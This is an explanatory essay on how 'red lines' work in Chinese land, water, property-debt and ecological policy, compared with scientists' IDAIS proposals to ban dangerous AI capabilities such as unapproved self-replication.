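# Red lines in Chinese governance and in proposals to ban dangerous AI

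## What a red line means in Chinese policy, diplomacy and AI safety

A red line is a limit that a government or other body has declared nobody may cross. For a county official in China, it can be the area of farmland the county has to keep as its share of a national minimum of 1.8 billion mu (about 120 million hectares). In AI safety, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a joint text by Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024, proposes that AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves unless people have explicitly approved the step and helped with it. China Daily explains the Chinese word, 红线 (hongxian), as a limit that people should not cross, which fits both cases but gives little idea of how either limit works.

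Both officials' and scientists' red lines can involve quantities and bans. Some Chinese red lines are numbers, while others are mapped zones with prohibitions. A 2019 guideline, as summarised in English by China's State Council, closes the core areas inside the "ecological protection red line" to all human activity. AI red lines can also depend on quantities. The Beijing statement rules out systems that can carry out cyberattacks causing "serious financial losses", so somebody has to decide how large a loss is serious.

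Zou Changxin, then deputy head of an environment ministry research institute in Nanjing, drew a more useful distinction in an interview for Dialogue Earth's *China's 'ecological red lines' unlikely to protect*. Zou separated "quantitative" from "qualitative" red lines by whether a loss can be made up elsewhere. A developer may build on reserved farmland in one place and make up the area in another. But if a red line protects an endangered species and the species dies out, nothing elsewhere can replace it.

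### From a plot on a drawing to a national total

The Chinese term began in town planning. Zheng and Ouyang (2014), in *生态红线的实践与思考* ("Practice and Consideration for Ecological Redlining"), write that it first referred to the plot of land that a planning department allocated to a builder, usually circled in red pen on the drawing, with legal force. Planners later used it for the edges of roads and the limits of buildings.

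In the notes to *城市规划基本术语标准* (1998), a national standard of planning terms from China's Ministry of Construction, the "road red line" marks the full planned width of a street, including space for the carriageway, pipes and cables, and roadside trees. No building or structure may cross it, although a building may stand further back. This oldest administrative sense of the term is close to what an English speaker would expect, since the line has a known location and must not be crossed.

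Wang Xiangrong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, writes in *Strategic Comments and Suggestions on the Red-line State Policy of Ecological Protection* that the meaning of "red line" later spread from limits on space to limits on quantity and quality. The best-known limit on quantity is the minimum area of farmland. According to Dialogue Earth, the term first came to wide public attention in March 2007, when Premier Wen Jiabao promised the National People's Congress, China's legislature, that the country would hold to that minimum.

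The change from a boundary to a total makes a breach harder to detect. An inspector can stand at a road red line and see whether a wall is over it. A national total falls through many small conversions of land, each of which could be harmless on its own, so somebody has to add them up to know whether the country is below the limit.

The state stretched the term further by applying it to environmental quality. Wang's list of the state's red lines in the mid-2010s includes two limits: a wetland area of at least 800 million mu by 2020 and a ceiling of 700 billion cubic metres on national water use by 2030. But it also includes a "red line of air pollution", under which cities were to bring the concentration of inhalable particles 10% below its 2012 level by 2017, and a "red line of carbon emission", which called for a cut of 40% to 45% in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP between 2005 and 2020.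 These are targets with deadlines, which the country had not yet met when the government set them. A city that missed its air target had failed to reach the line rather than crossed it.

Wang gives much the same reason as Zheng and Ouyang for the term's rise in environmental policy: the central leadership borrowed it to convey that protection was serious and inviolable. The term's force also attracted other agencies. Wang reports that the forestry, water, marine and environmental authorities each designated their own red lines, and counts at least half a dozen competing names for the environmental kind. When Dialogue Earth asked whether the environment ministry's red line was the same as the one President Xi Jinping had spoken of, Zou answered "not entirely".

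### Three zones and three lines

Land planners now use a scheme called 三区三线. The Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *三区三线* (2023) gives the official English as "Three zones delineated by three lines for land use". The agricultural zone has a red line for farmland and "permanent basic cropland", the ecological zone has a red line for conservation, and the urban zone has a "boundary line" for development.

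Only the farmland and ecological lines are called 红线 (red lines) in Chinese. The urban line is a 边界 (boundary), and the three together are called 控制线 (control lines). English reports lose this distinction. China Daily's *State Council unveils guideline on red lines of spatial planning* presents all three as red lines, so a reader who knows the policy only in English will think the term covers more than it does. Before the government reorganisation of 2018, different ministries led the work on each line, according to Zhang, Wang and Yin (2019), whose *国土空间规划"三条控制线"划定的沈阳实践与优化探索* draws on their planning work in the city of Shenyang. The resulting lines overlapped and were hard to manage, and the new Ministry of Natural Resources took over the planning system.

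*保护责任与发展权利统筹* ("Coordinating Protection Responsibility and Development Rights") examines the rules for drawing the lines and how national figures are passed down to counties. Planners drew the ecological line by judging how important each area's natural functions were. For farmland, they divided the national task level by level under uniform rules and assigned the shares to particular pieces of land. For towns, they used a multiple that determines how far the urban boundary may expand. The study describes a long period of bargaining over the rules, because localities cannot develop the land they must protect. The county official's red line therefore reflects both what the land can bear and what different levels of government settled on. The study also finds that the uniform rules made too little allowance for regional differences and left some farmland scattered and some new urban land fragmented.

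### Bottom lines, and warnings to other states

Chinese policy texts often pair 红线 with 底线 (dixian), "bottom line", meaning the minimum that people must preserve. China Daily's *Bottom line译为"底线"吗?* (2007), an essay on whether the two expressions translate each other, traces the English phrase to the last line of a company's accounts, which shows the profit or loss. Like a red line, a 底线 can be a number or a principle. In the essay's Chinese examples, a reporter guesses that a city's "bottom line" for treating SARS patients is 6,000 people, and the one-China principle "is our bottom line".

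Some writers treat "red line" and "bottom line" as equivalents. Zheng and Ouyang state that a red line is a bottom line, and Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the connotation of the ecological conservation redline from its delineation process*, call the ecological red line the bottom line of national ecological security. The central guideline of 2017, as translated in Xinhua's *China to complete drawing ecological 'red line' by 2020* (2017), calls it both a "bottom line" and a "lifeline". Other schemes distinguish the two terms. Dialogue Earth's *Ecological red lines from words to action* describes "three lines, one list" (its three lines are not those of land planning), in which red lines mark areas closed to development, separate baselines set the minimum environmental quality, and upper limits cap resource use. Roughly, a red line is a limit that people must not cross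 and a bottom line is a level below which something must not fall, though usage is too loose for this distinction to hold every time.

The pairing is also easy to miss in translation. 底线思维, a favourite phrase of Xi's, literally means "bottom-line thinking", but Xi'an International Studies University's *百个双语词汇98底线思维* (2021) gives the official-style English as "Preparing for Worst-Case Scenarios", which omits the word "line".

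In diplomacy, a red line is one state's warning that a certain act by another will bring a serious response. A government cannot set quotas for another government or send inspectors to its counties, so the line's effect depends on whether the other side believes the warning. In this sense, English "red line" often corresponds to 底线 rather than 红线. The University of Hong Kong's glossary entry *red line 底線* pairs the terms this way, using Foreign Minister Wang Yi's May 2020 warning to the United States over Taiwan as its example. The Hong Kong broadcaster Now News reported him as warning Washington not to challenge Beijing's 底線, and *Time* magazine wrote "red line". These are journalists' wordings rather than a transcript, but they show which terms readers of each language would have seen.

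### Red lines for AI, and the scientists who proposed them

In AI safety, a red line is a proposed ban. World Economic Forum (2025) divides these into bans on unacceptable uses, which restrict what people do with the technology, and bans on unacceptable behaviours, which restrict what an AI system does, whether or not a person asked for it. The European Union's AI Act limits use, for example by restricting AI-based video surveillance. The Beijing rule on self-copying applies to the system itself and goes further than a ban on behaviour, because it says that no system should be *able* to copy itself unaided. Chinese researchers also use the term in this sense. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues at two Beijing institutes, is about "redlines" against threats to human existence.

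The Beijing statement came out of a Track II dialogue. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, defines Track II diplomacy as informal, non-government contact. Academics, former officials or civil society leaders discuss matters that official ("Track 1") diplomats may not be free or willing to raise openly. The participants cannot commit a state to anything, but they can work out a position in detail and take it back to their own countries.

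The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of such meetings. The computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley started it in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Meetings followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. Their organiser, the Safe AI Forum, began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), is now an independent non-profit. The first IDAIS statement, published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, recommended red lines whose crossing would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies.

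The Beijing meeting shows how Track II works. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that participants spent the first day on technical and governance discussions that ended in the consensus statement, and on the second day presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". This is the organisers' description, and enthusiasm at a meeting is weak evidence that officials will act. Zhang went further later that year. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes the Tsinghua professor as saying that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference for policies and regulations. Zhang is a founder of the series and did not name a policy.

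There is independent reason to think the channel is real. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, observes that senior academics often have a stronger voice in Chinese policy than their American counterparts because they tend to fill the government's advisory bodies. Xue Lan, who took part in Beijing, chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. Sheehan also points to a second word whose meaning shifts between the languages, 安全 (anquan), which can mean safety or security. Chinese officials use it for anything from catastrophic accidents to politically sensitive content. The word appears in IDAIS's Chinese name, 人工智能安全国际对话, as given by Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

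### Six questions to ask of any red line

Because the term "red line" specifies so little, each kind raises the same six questions: what it limits, who draws it, whom it binds, what exceptions it allows, how anyone would detect a breach, and what follows a breach.

For land, it is fairly clear what a red line limits, who sets it and who has to keep it. The farmland line limits the loss of farmland, the central authorities set the total area, and local governments have to maintain their shares. Provincial governments issue the ecological lines with the State Council's approval, according to the CPC Central Committee and State Council's *Several Opinions on Delineating and Strictly Observing the Ecological Protection Red Lines*. In diplomacy, the state that draws the line and the state that should respect it are rivals, or at least equals. The AI case is stranger because "No AI system should"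 applies to software, which cannot hold a legal duty, and the scientists who wrote it have no authority over anyone. IDAIS partly addresses this by proposing that developers be required to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines, and by asking national regulators to adopt matching requirements.

Exceptions can change what a red line prohibits. An AI may copy itself if humans approve, and a field may be lost if other land replaces it, so both rules depend heavily on who judges whether the approval or replacement is good enough. Methods for detecting violations are more developed for land than for AI. Wang could recommend regular surveys and remote monitoring, which already existed, while the Beijing statement calls on researchers to develop ways to make its red lines testable before any serious risk of a crossing arises.

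Even a Chinese red line does not automatically carry a penalty for a breach. In the mid-2010s, Wang worried that the ecological red line would become a "hanging line" that nobody put into practice. Zheng and Ouyang wanted administrative, civil and criminal liability for those who damaged the protected areas, and lifelong accountability for officials whose reckless decisions did serious harm there. They used a different term, 高压线 (high-voltage line), for a red line backed by those consequences.

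## Numerical red lines: farmland, water and property debt

In July 2007 Xu Shaoshi, then minister of land and resources, called the farmland floor of 1.8 billion mu a high-voltage line "which nobody can touch", according to AP's *China draws line in the sand to defend arable land* (2007). But the national total falls as individual fields are lost, so the state needs rules that connect each field to the total.

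CGTN's *'Red line' policy protects China's arable land* explains the figure of 1.8 billion mu by dividing it among 1.4 billion people, which gives about 1.29 mu, or roughly 860 square metres, each. An expert CGTN interviewed feared relying on imports, because large Chinese purchases push up world prices and exporters may stop selling in a crisis. These risks explain why the government wanted a floor, but not why it chose 1.8 billion mu, since dividing land by people does not show how much land a person needs. The floor has nevertheless stayed at the level Wen Jiabao set. The government's 2022 work report repeated it, according to Xinhua's *China must ensure area of farmland above redline* (2022).

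### From the national floor to a field

Officials work to a target higher than the floor. Central opinions that Xinhua's Chinese service (新华社) published in September 2024 call for the country to keep at least 1.865 billion mu of farmland, about 124 million hectares. Officials pass this target down through land-use plans. The legislature adopted a farmland law in August 2026 that sets out the steps for doing this and takes effect on 1 January 2027. 人民日报 printed the text in *《中华人民共和国耕地保护和质量提升法》自2027年1月1日起施行* (2026).

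Each plan sets how much farmland to keep and how much of it to designate as "permanent basic farmland", the most productive land, which gets the strictest protection. Permanent basic farmland should generally make up at least 80% of a province's farmland. County officials turn the target for this land into boundaries on a map, township by township, and the state records every plot in a national database. A government that wants a lower target needs permission from whoever approved the original plan.

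Under the law, a province's top leaders are personally the "first" people responsible for its farmland, and Party and government leaders share the duty. If the province's farmland shrinks, the State Council orders it to replace the loss with land of equal quantity and quality by a deadline, and two ministries inspect the result. Wang Libin (2026) reports for Xinhua, in *耕地保护和质量提升法2027年1月1日起施行*, that the state also assesses leaders on farmland and includes it in the natural resource audit officials face when they leave a post.

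Localities that fail to act on the findings of national land inspectors face a harsher sanction. Once they are ordered to correct the problem, the state stops processing their applications to convert farmland and expropriate land, a ministry official explained in CCTV News's *首部耕地保护专门立法 专家解读多项"首次"* (2026). For a local government that wants to build, this could be worse than a fine.

Detection relies on satellites and surveys. Under the national monitoring plan for 2026, *2026年度一体化调查监测实施方案*, specialists check images of the whole land area every quarter, while surveyors update land use county by county. The Ministry of Natural Resources (自然资源部) has published a model case of enforcement from Xinzhou, Shanxi province. In May 2022 a company there dumped construction spoil without permission on about 55 mu of land, including 52 mu of farmland. The local land bureau ordered it to stop in June, then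 fined it and told it to restore the site in July. Discipline inspectors punished eight people in August, and by September the farmland was being cultivated again. Because the ministry chose this case as a model, it shows how enforcement is meant to work rather than how it usually works.

### A thousand mu for a thousand mu

Under the compensation rule, individual fields can be built on without reducing the total area of farmland. Whoever builds on farmland must supply an equal amount elsewhere. A builder who cannot do so, or whose replacement land falls short, pays a reclamation fee to fund new farmland. The fee for permanent basic farmland is twice the highest local rate. Only major national projects, such as energy, transport, water and military works, may take that land, and only with the State Council's approval.

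Suppose a city builds on 1,000 mu (about 67 hectares) of flat, irrigated land that yields 500 kilograms of grain per mu each year. It then clears 1,000 mu of hillside that yields 300 kilograms. (The yields are invented for the example.)

- Change in farmland area: −1,000 + 1,000 = 0 mu.
- Change in the harvest: (1,000 × 300) − (1,000 × 500) = −200,000 kilograms, or 200 tonnes a year.

A red line based only on area does not reflect the lost grain. To replace that grain, the city would have to supply about 1,667 mu of hillside. If many cities made the same swap, the country could stay above 1.8 billion mu indefinitely while growing less food, which the floor was meant to prevent.

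The 2026 law addresses this by banning builders from taking more farmland than they supply, replacing good land with poor, or replacing unbroken land with scattered plots. Land that fails the quality standard cannot count as replacement, and slopes steeper than 25 degrees are in principle ineligible. Builders must also reuse the topsoil they remove, such as to improve poor fields. The rules also cover farmland lost to uses other than construction, which the county government must replace.

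Provincial governments certify the quality of the replacement land, although they also have to meet the farmland target and have reasons to want more construction. The ministries in Beijing supervise them, but a ministry that checks only a sample of cases can miss generous grading in the rest.

The evidence on how often cities have swapped good land for bad is indirect and does not give a rate. The 2024 central opinions demanded that officials "resolutely" prevent such swaps, and lawmakers would probably not have repeated the ban two years later if the practice were unknown. In the 2023 land survey, the main source of land returning to cultivation was good farmland on the plains that had earlier gone out of use, according to the daily Jinri Dinghai (2025), which reported the natural resources ministry's annual bulletin. Good land had therefore been leaving the farmland total, though some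 of it may have become orchards or woods rather than building sites.

A province with very little spare land can also ask the State Council to let it supply the replacement land in another province. Zou told Dialogue Earth that the environment ministry's ecological red line, by contrast, allows no swaps.

### Has the floor held?

In 2007, China looked likely to breach its farmland red line of 120 million hectares. *Area of arable land may drop below red line* (Xin, 2007) reported that farmland had shrunk by 307,000 hectares in a year, and that construction had taken 289,000 hectares against a planned 267,000. An official warned that at this pace the country would breach the line in six years. Six years of such losses add up to about 1.8 million hectares, which implies that China then had a little under 122 million hectares of farmland.

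Xinhua (2025) reported natural resources minister Guan Zhi'ou as saying that total farmland was nearly 1.94 billion mu (129.33 million hectares) at the end of 2024. The red line has held on the official figures, with farmland some 140 million mu above the floor and 75 million above the working target.

Most of the difference between the two totals, over 7 million hectares, probably comes from changes in how surveyors counted rather than from new farmland. Guan put the increase since 2020 at 28 million mu, less than 2 million hectares. When the 2026 law passed, Legal Daily's *为夯实国家粮食安全根基提供法治保障* (2026) credited recent policy with having "initially" checked a continuing decline, and a total that kept declining cannot also have risen by several million hectares. The breach that seemed six years away may have receded partly because measurement improved.

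Even current figures can mislead. People's Daily's *China intensifies farmland protection efforts* (2026) gives China's arable land as about 124 million hectares, which matches the target rather than the surveyed area. Someone who compared it with Guan's figure would wrongly conclude that the country had lost 5 million hectares in eighteen months.

Legal Daily also reports that people still use farmland for non-agricultural purposes and for crops other than grain. Planting other crops can reduce the food supply even if nobody builds on the land. Protecting farmland requires localities to give up development, and builders pay the fees as part of a project's cost.

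### Three limits on water

New fields need water, and farming already takes most of the water that people withdraw in China's drylands. A province that opens dryland fields to meet its farmland target can therefore come up against a separate set of red lines. The State Council set these in 2012, with limits for 2030:

- **Total use:** no more than 700 billion cubic metres a year nationally.
- **Efficiency:** no more than 40 cubic metres for every 10,000 yuan of industrial value added, at 2000 prices, and an irrigation coefficient of at least 0.6. The coefficient is the share of irrigation water that crops can actually use.
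- **Pollution:** no more pollution entering rivers and lakes than the designated stretches of water can absorb.

Nickum, Jia and Moore, in a chapter on China's water policy this century, find the scheme significant because it joins three matters that policymakers often handle separately. The scheme needs a cap on total use as well as an efficiency standard because a factory can meet the standard without using less water. Suppose a factory uses 50,000 cubic metres of water to produce 10 million yuan of value added, or 50 cubic metres per 10,000 yuan. If it switches to more expensive products and produces 12.5 million yuan of value added with the same amount of water, its figure falls to 40, which meets the standard.

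China has stayed well below its national cap on water use. Total use stayed at around 610 billion cubic metres even as GDP doubled between 2014 and 2023, and water use per unit of industrial value added fell by 55.1%, according to the government's website, gov.cn. The cap is 15% above actual use, so it does little to constrain the country as a whole. It may still restrict use in dry regions, since lower levels of government set more detailed goals.

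Progress on irrigation has been slower. A January 2026 announcement from the water ministry, carried by the People's Government of Hunan Province, still lists a coefficient above 0.6 as a goal for the end of 2030, so this red line, like the one for air pollution, is a target that has yet to be reached.

The effect of the red lines themselves is harder to determine. *Drop by Drop, Better Management Makes Dents in China's Water Stress*, from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, compared water withdrawals in 2001, 2010 and 2015. Its title credits better management with some improvement. But only one of those years falls after 2012, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the new limits from the effects of other changes in the economy.

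### Three ratios for property developers

In August 2020 China's central bank and housing ministry applied the same term to private balance sheets. They outlined three debt limits to twelve large developers at a meeting in Beijing, and the press called them the "three red lines". The regulators did not publish the rules, so the figures come from press reports and analysts. BOFIT (2021), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, gives the same three limits as UBS's *China's three red lines*, which defines them more closely:

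1. Liabilities, leaving out advance payments from home buyers, must be below 70% of assets.
2. Net debt (borrowing minus cash) must be below 100% of equity.
3. Cash must be greater than short-term debt.

A developer that crosses a line loses some of its permission to borrow more, but does not have to close or repay all its debt at once. A firm may increase its debt by 15% a year if it meets all three tests, minus five percentage points for each line it crosses, according to finews.asia's *Top Chinese Developers Breach Beijing's «Red Lines» on Debt*. S&P Global (China) Ratings (2020) sorted developers by colour on the same basis, and Chinese researchers have since used colours to grade AI models.

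| Lines crossed | Colour | Debt growth allowed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Green | 15% |
| One | Yellow | 10% |
| Two | Orange | 5% |
| Three | Red | None |

An imaginary developer has assets of 500 billion yuan and liabilities of 420 billion, leaving 80 billion of equity. Its liabilities include 100 billion in advance payments for unfinished flats and 150 billion in borrowing, of which 40 billion is due within a year. It holds 50 billion in cash.

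On the first test, subtracting the advance payments from both liabilities and assets gives 320 ÷ 400, or 80%, so the firm crosses the line. Its net debt is 100 billion yuan, or 125% of equity, so it also crosses the second line. It passes the third test because its cash is 1.25 times its short-term debt. The firm is therefore orange and may increase its borrowing by 5%, from 150 billion to 157.5 billion yuan.

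The first result depends on the formula. If the regulators subtract advance payments from liabilities but not from assets, the ratio is 320 ÷ 500, or 64%. The firm then passes this test, moves into the yellow category and may borrow another 7.5 billion. Regulators had not announced their official calculations, which left some definitions unclear, according to Bloomberg's *What China's Three Red Lines Mean for Property Firms*.

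The firm could also improve its colour without becoming any safer. If it moved 25 billion yuan of debt, along with matching assets, to an affiliate outside its accounts, its net debt would fall to 94% of equity and it would pass the second test, but the group would owe as much as before. *China's property developers seek to dodge new rules with shift of debt* (Jim, 2020), a Reuters report, cites sources who said developers were rushing to shift debt in similar ways within weeks of the Beijing meeting. As with the hillside field, the firm would meet the numerical requirement without achieving its purpose.

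Evergrande, one of the country's largest developers, crossed all three lines at the start, which put it in the red group, whose members could take on no new debt. A later review, reported by finews.asia, found that it crossed only two. Although the company was recovering by this measure, its shares fell from a peak of more than HK$25 in 2020 to a few cents, according to CUHK Business School in Hong Kong.

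Of 85 developers that the Beike Research Institute tracked in 2021, 53 crossed at least one line, according to The China Project's *China's 'three red lines' policy to safeguard the property sector isn't working*. Of those, 32 were yellow, 13 orange and 8 red, while the remaining 32 developers were green. Developers' defaulted bonds rose from 6.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 20.3 billion in 2020 and a record 46.8 billion in 2021.

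In Caixin Global's *Developers Face New Debt Limits as Property Crackdown Continues* (2020), an executive at a midsize Shenzhen developer had predicted "the death of a large number" of smaller firms. But Bloomberg judged in the 2020 version of its explainer that the rules would probably not crush the economy, because developers' debt growth had already slowed from 53% in 2017 to 16% in 2019, close to the rate still allowed for green firms.

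The defaults alone do not show how much harm the policy did, because they were already rising in 2020, when the limits were only months old, and the firms under most pressure were those that had borrowed most. CUHK Business School describes research that found a higher risk of share-price crashes at more indebted developers and attributed a reduction in this risk to the red lines. The policy could have reduced this risk and still caused some defaults. Lower debt makes a developer safer in the long run, but a firm that relies on new loans to repay old ones may fail when regulators stop the new loans.

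The limits also made an orderly rescue harder. Distressed developers could raise cash by selling projects to healthier ones, but a developer that borrowed to buy them risked crossing the lines itself. In December 2021, according to Bloomberg, regulators reportedly quietly stopped counting loans for mergers and acquisitions toward the limits.

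## The ecological protection red line: a mapped zone with graded bans

The ecological protection red line (生态保护红线) covers particular places, unlike the national farmland floor, which can be met even if a warehouse is built on any given field. A glacier, a mangrove swamp or a stretch of forest is either inside the line or outside it, and planting trees in another province does not make up for building a factory inside.

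### From a policy paper to the 2026 code

The State Council first proposed an "ecological red line" in 2011, in a paper on environmental work, and officials began trial mapping in 2012, according to People's Daily's *从三组卫星遥感图看生态保护成效* (2026). The legislature then revised the Environmental Protection Law, and the revision took effect in 2015. Li Defeng's master's thesis on the legal problems of the red line, *生态保护红线法律问题研究* (2023), treats that revision as the red line's formal beginning. The idea seemed to have little influence on policy until Chen Jining took over the environment ministry in 2015, according to Liu's *Ecological red lines*.

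In February 2017 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions that required every province to draw a red line. According to *Some opinions on delimiting and strictly guarding the red line*, an English abstract from the United Nations Environment Programme, the Beijing region and the provinces along the Yangtze had until the end of 2017, and the other provinces had until the end of 2018. The whole system was due by the end of 2020. China completed the map in 2022, two years late.

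The red line now rests on Article 60 of the Ecological and Environmental Code. The Code came into force on 15 August 2026, as Science and Technology Daily's *Ecological and Environmental Code Comes into Force* (2026) reported. It repealed the Environmental Protection Law and nine other laws, according to a briefing from Fujian province's finance department. Article 60 gives priority for inclusion to the areas with the most important ecological functions and the most fragile areas. Anyone who builds or exploits natural resources must comply with the red line, and provincial governments must supervise human activity inside it and regularly assess the results.

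The rules on what people may do inside the line are in a notice that three central ministries issued in 2022, *关于加强生态保护红线管理的通知（试行）*, not in Article 60. The ministries issued the notice "for trial implementation" (试行). In April 2026, a month after the legislature adopted the Code, People's Daily still cited it as the document that sets out the controls.

### A quarter of the land, then almost a third

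In 2018 Caixin Global's *China Draws 'Red Line' to Protect Green Land* reported a plan to bar development on nearly a quarter of the country. Zou and Liu (2019), researchers at the environment ministry's institute in Nanjing, put the area at about 25% of China's land in a presentation in Montreal and labelled the figure an initial result.

The final area is larger, at about 3.19 million square kilometres according to People's Daily, of which 3.04 million are land and 150,000 are sea. The land part is roughly 32% of China's land area of about 9.6 million square kilometres. The sea part is about 5% of the roughly 3 million square kilometres of sea that China claims, some of which its neighbours dispute.

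Part of the increase probably comes from the final round, when planners had to include everything that qualified. They added mangroves, coral reefs, seagrass beds, glaciers and permanent snow, as well as the habitats of species with very small populations. But Zou and Liu already listed glaciers and those habitats in 2019, so these additions cannot explain the whole increase.

The third of the land inside the red line contains much less than a third of the places where people want to build. Ma Jun, who directs a Beijing environmental organisation, told Caixin Global that the line would probably include large parts of the sparsely populated west, along with natural pockets in the crowded east. The restrictions are likely to cost more per square kilometre in those eastern pockets.

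### How officials draw the line

Planners begin with two scientific assessments. They grade land first by how much it contributes to storing water, supporting wildlife, holding soil in place, or blocking wind and stabilizing sand, and then by how easily it would erode or turn to desert. Zou and Liu break each assessment into six steps: dividing the territory into units, choosing a method, preparing the data, running a model, grading the results and checking them on site. Planners then overlay the resulting maps to find the most important and most fragile land, and add existing reserves and other protected areas.

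Planners must then reconcile the scientific map with existing plans. They compare it with land-use data at a scale of 1:10,000, or with satellite images with a resolution of five metres or finer, and set aside space for development and major infrastructure. Counties submit objections and exact plot boundaries, while the central government ensures that nationally important areas stay inside the red line. According to the 2017 opinions of the CPC Central Committee and State Council, the boundary follows a forest line, a snow line, a watershed, a lake or the limit of an existing reserve where possible.

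Early trials had shown why this stage was necessary. Zou Changxin, the first of the two researchers, told Dialogue Earth that the environment ministry found that land it wanted to protect already had approval for other uses under statutory plans, perhaps as an industrial zone or a port. He also thought that officials had drawn unscientific boundaries for many older reserves, making them too large in the hope of attracting funds, and then lacked the staff and money to protect them. Since the later procedure took in all the important protected areas, the red line may have kept some of those oversized boundaries.

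Under UNEP's *Guidelines on delimitation of ecological protection red line*, central ministries set the national design and settle how the lines meet at provincial borders. Each province draws its own line, the State Council approves it, and the province publishes it. Surveyors then fix the boundary on the ground. Zou considered boundary markers essential to enforcement because people need to know where the line is before they can be blamed for crossing it.

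### What the zones forbid

The ban has two main grades. In the core protection zones of nature reserves and national parks, the rules forbid human activity in principle, although Beijing's municipal rules allow for exceptions in national regulations. In the rest of the red line, the 2022 notice forbids construction for development or production and allows only "limited human activities" that do not damage ecological functions. Where the red line contains a scenic area or a source of drinking water, the laws on those places also apply.

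The list of limited activities is long. It includes patrols, research, disaster relief, military work and approved archaeology. The entries that bear most on the land's future are these, with the mining rules taken from Guangdong province's list:

| Activity | Condition |
|---|---|
| Farming, grazing and fishing by existing residents | No expansion of fields, built land or grazing intensity |
| Tourism | "Moderate", with no damage to ecological functions |
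| Linear infrastructure, such as roads and pipelines | Necessary, unavoidable and in line with the land plan |
| Oil and gas extraction under existing licences | No expansion of the area in use |
| Exploration for copper, lithium, cobalt and some other strategic minerals | Permitted, with mining to follow if national strategy requires it |
| Uranium exploration and mining | Permitted, with registration of mining rights |

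Local governments set the detailed rules, which can be permissive. Guangxi lets residents build facilities such as houses, schools, cultural centres and docks, and allows cableways and "ecological car parks" for visitors. Some of this construction is unavoidable because people live inside the line. But whether a cableway leaves a mountain's ecological functions intact is a judgement that depends on who makes it.

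In Beijing, the procedure for certifying a project as a limited activity depends on the land approval it needs. If it needs new construction land, a district government or planning body first argues the case, several city departments review it together, and the city government issues the certificate. If it needs planning permission but no new construction land, the district or planning body can certify it alone. Smaller works need no certificate, and the ordinary departments supervise them. Under Shanghai's procedure of April 2025, a district government or an industry department similarly prepares the case, with an expert opinion attached, and the city's planning bureau then considers it. In both cities, the body that first judges whether the activity is harmless may also want the project to go ahead.

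Beijing's rules exempt "major national strategic projects" from the restriction to harmless activities. These projects qualify because of their importance to the state, so a railway could go ahead even if it would fail the test for a limited activity. Under the Code, it would still need an approved environmental impact assessment before construction.

### Moving the line instead of crossing it

Li Linxu (2022), in *China to Strengthen Management of Ecological Conservation Red Lines*, reported that under the ministries' notice, nobody may adjust a province's line without approval once it has been drawn. The State Council approves the lines, so a county that wants an industrial park cannot redraw the line itself. The environment ministry's supervision rules, *生态保护红线生态环境监督办法（试行）*, also require its officials to check how any adjustment affects the environment.

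Guangdong's list shows how the red line can be lawfully adjusted. If a company already has a licence to explore for oil inside the line and finds a deposit worth extracting, national rules allow the land or sea that its wells will occupy to be removed from the protected zone. This happens before the company starts building.

According to Zou and Liu's summary of the management principles, the protected area may grow but not shrink, except for major national infrastructure and projects that secure people's livelihoods. An inspector who looks only for buildings inside the current boundary would miss any land that had been removed from the zone. Finding such losses requires comparing the current map with the one the State Council approved.

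Li Defeng's thesis also describes the opposite problem, that local governments had no proper mechanism for adjusting the lines and so could not balance the need for changes against the demand that the lines stay fixed. Some changes are reasonable, since a first map of 3 million square kilometres will contain mistakes. If officials cannot correct a line openly, they may be tempted to ignore it.

### Why it resembles a ban more than a quota

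The ecological functions of the land inside the line must not decline, its area must not shrink and its protected character must not change. Chinese officials call these requirements the "three no's" (三不). Zou used them to explain how the environment ministry's red line differed from those of other departments, and the example of the extinct species shows why it differed.

The Hainan gibbon, an ape found only on the island of Hainan, is a real case similar to Zou's example. People's Daily reports that 44 of them live in seven family groups in the island's rainforest national park. If a developer cleared their forest and planted the same area of trees elsewhere, the total forest area would stay the same, but the gibbons could still die out. Under the farmland compensation rule, by contrast, the replacement field is supposed to do the same job as the lost one.

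The farmland floor is breached only when total farmland falls below it, but a single unauthorised factory inside the ecological red line is a violation, however much protected land remains. Because one act can breach it, the ecological line is the Chinese red line that most resembles the bans scientists have proposed for AI.

Zou's argument is weaker for some of the land inside the line. Much of that land was included because it stores water or holds soil, and people can sometimes restore those functions. People's Daily reports that the authorities in Xinyu, a city in Jiangxi province, spent 260 million yuan from government bonds on 1,278 mu (about 85 hectares) of abandoned mine land and raised its plant cover from under 10% to 80%. Plant cover is a crude measure, and restoring a mine site doesn't show that people could restore an old forest. Still, if people can rebuild a function, the case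 for refusing any exchange depends on cost, delay and the risk of failure rather than on permanent loss.

Allowing exchanges would also create a practical problem, because officials would have to judge whether one wetland is worth as much as another. The farmland rules show how easily quality can fall while an area target is still met. A flat ban avoids that comparison, though the exceptions still require some of it.

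In the Code, "compensation" for the red line means state payments to regions, organisations and individuals for protecting land, not payments by developers for the right to use it. The state gives more support to regions where the red line covers a larger share of the territory.

In Hainan, the authorities moved 459 households, 1,975 people in all, out of the park's core to make room for the gibbons. Some had lived in the forest for generations. According to People's Daily, their average annual income rose from a little over 2,000 yuan to more than 20,000 because of rubber trees they received in exchange for their land and new businesses such as growing mushrooms. A village leader told the paper that people had at first been reluctant to leave. These figures and interviews come from a state newspaper, and they do not show how much incomes would have risen without the move.

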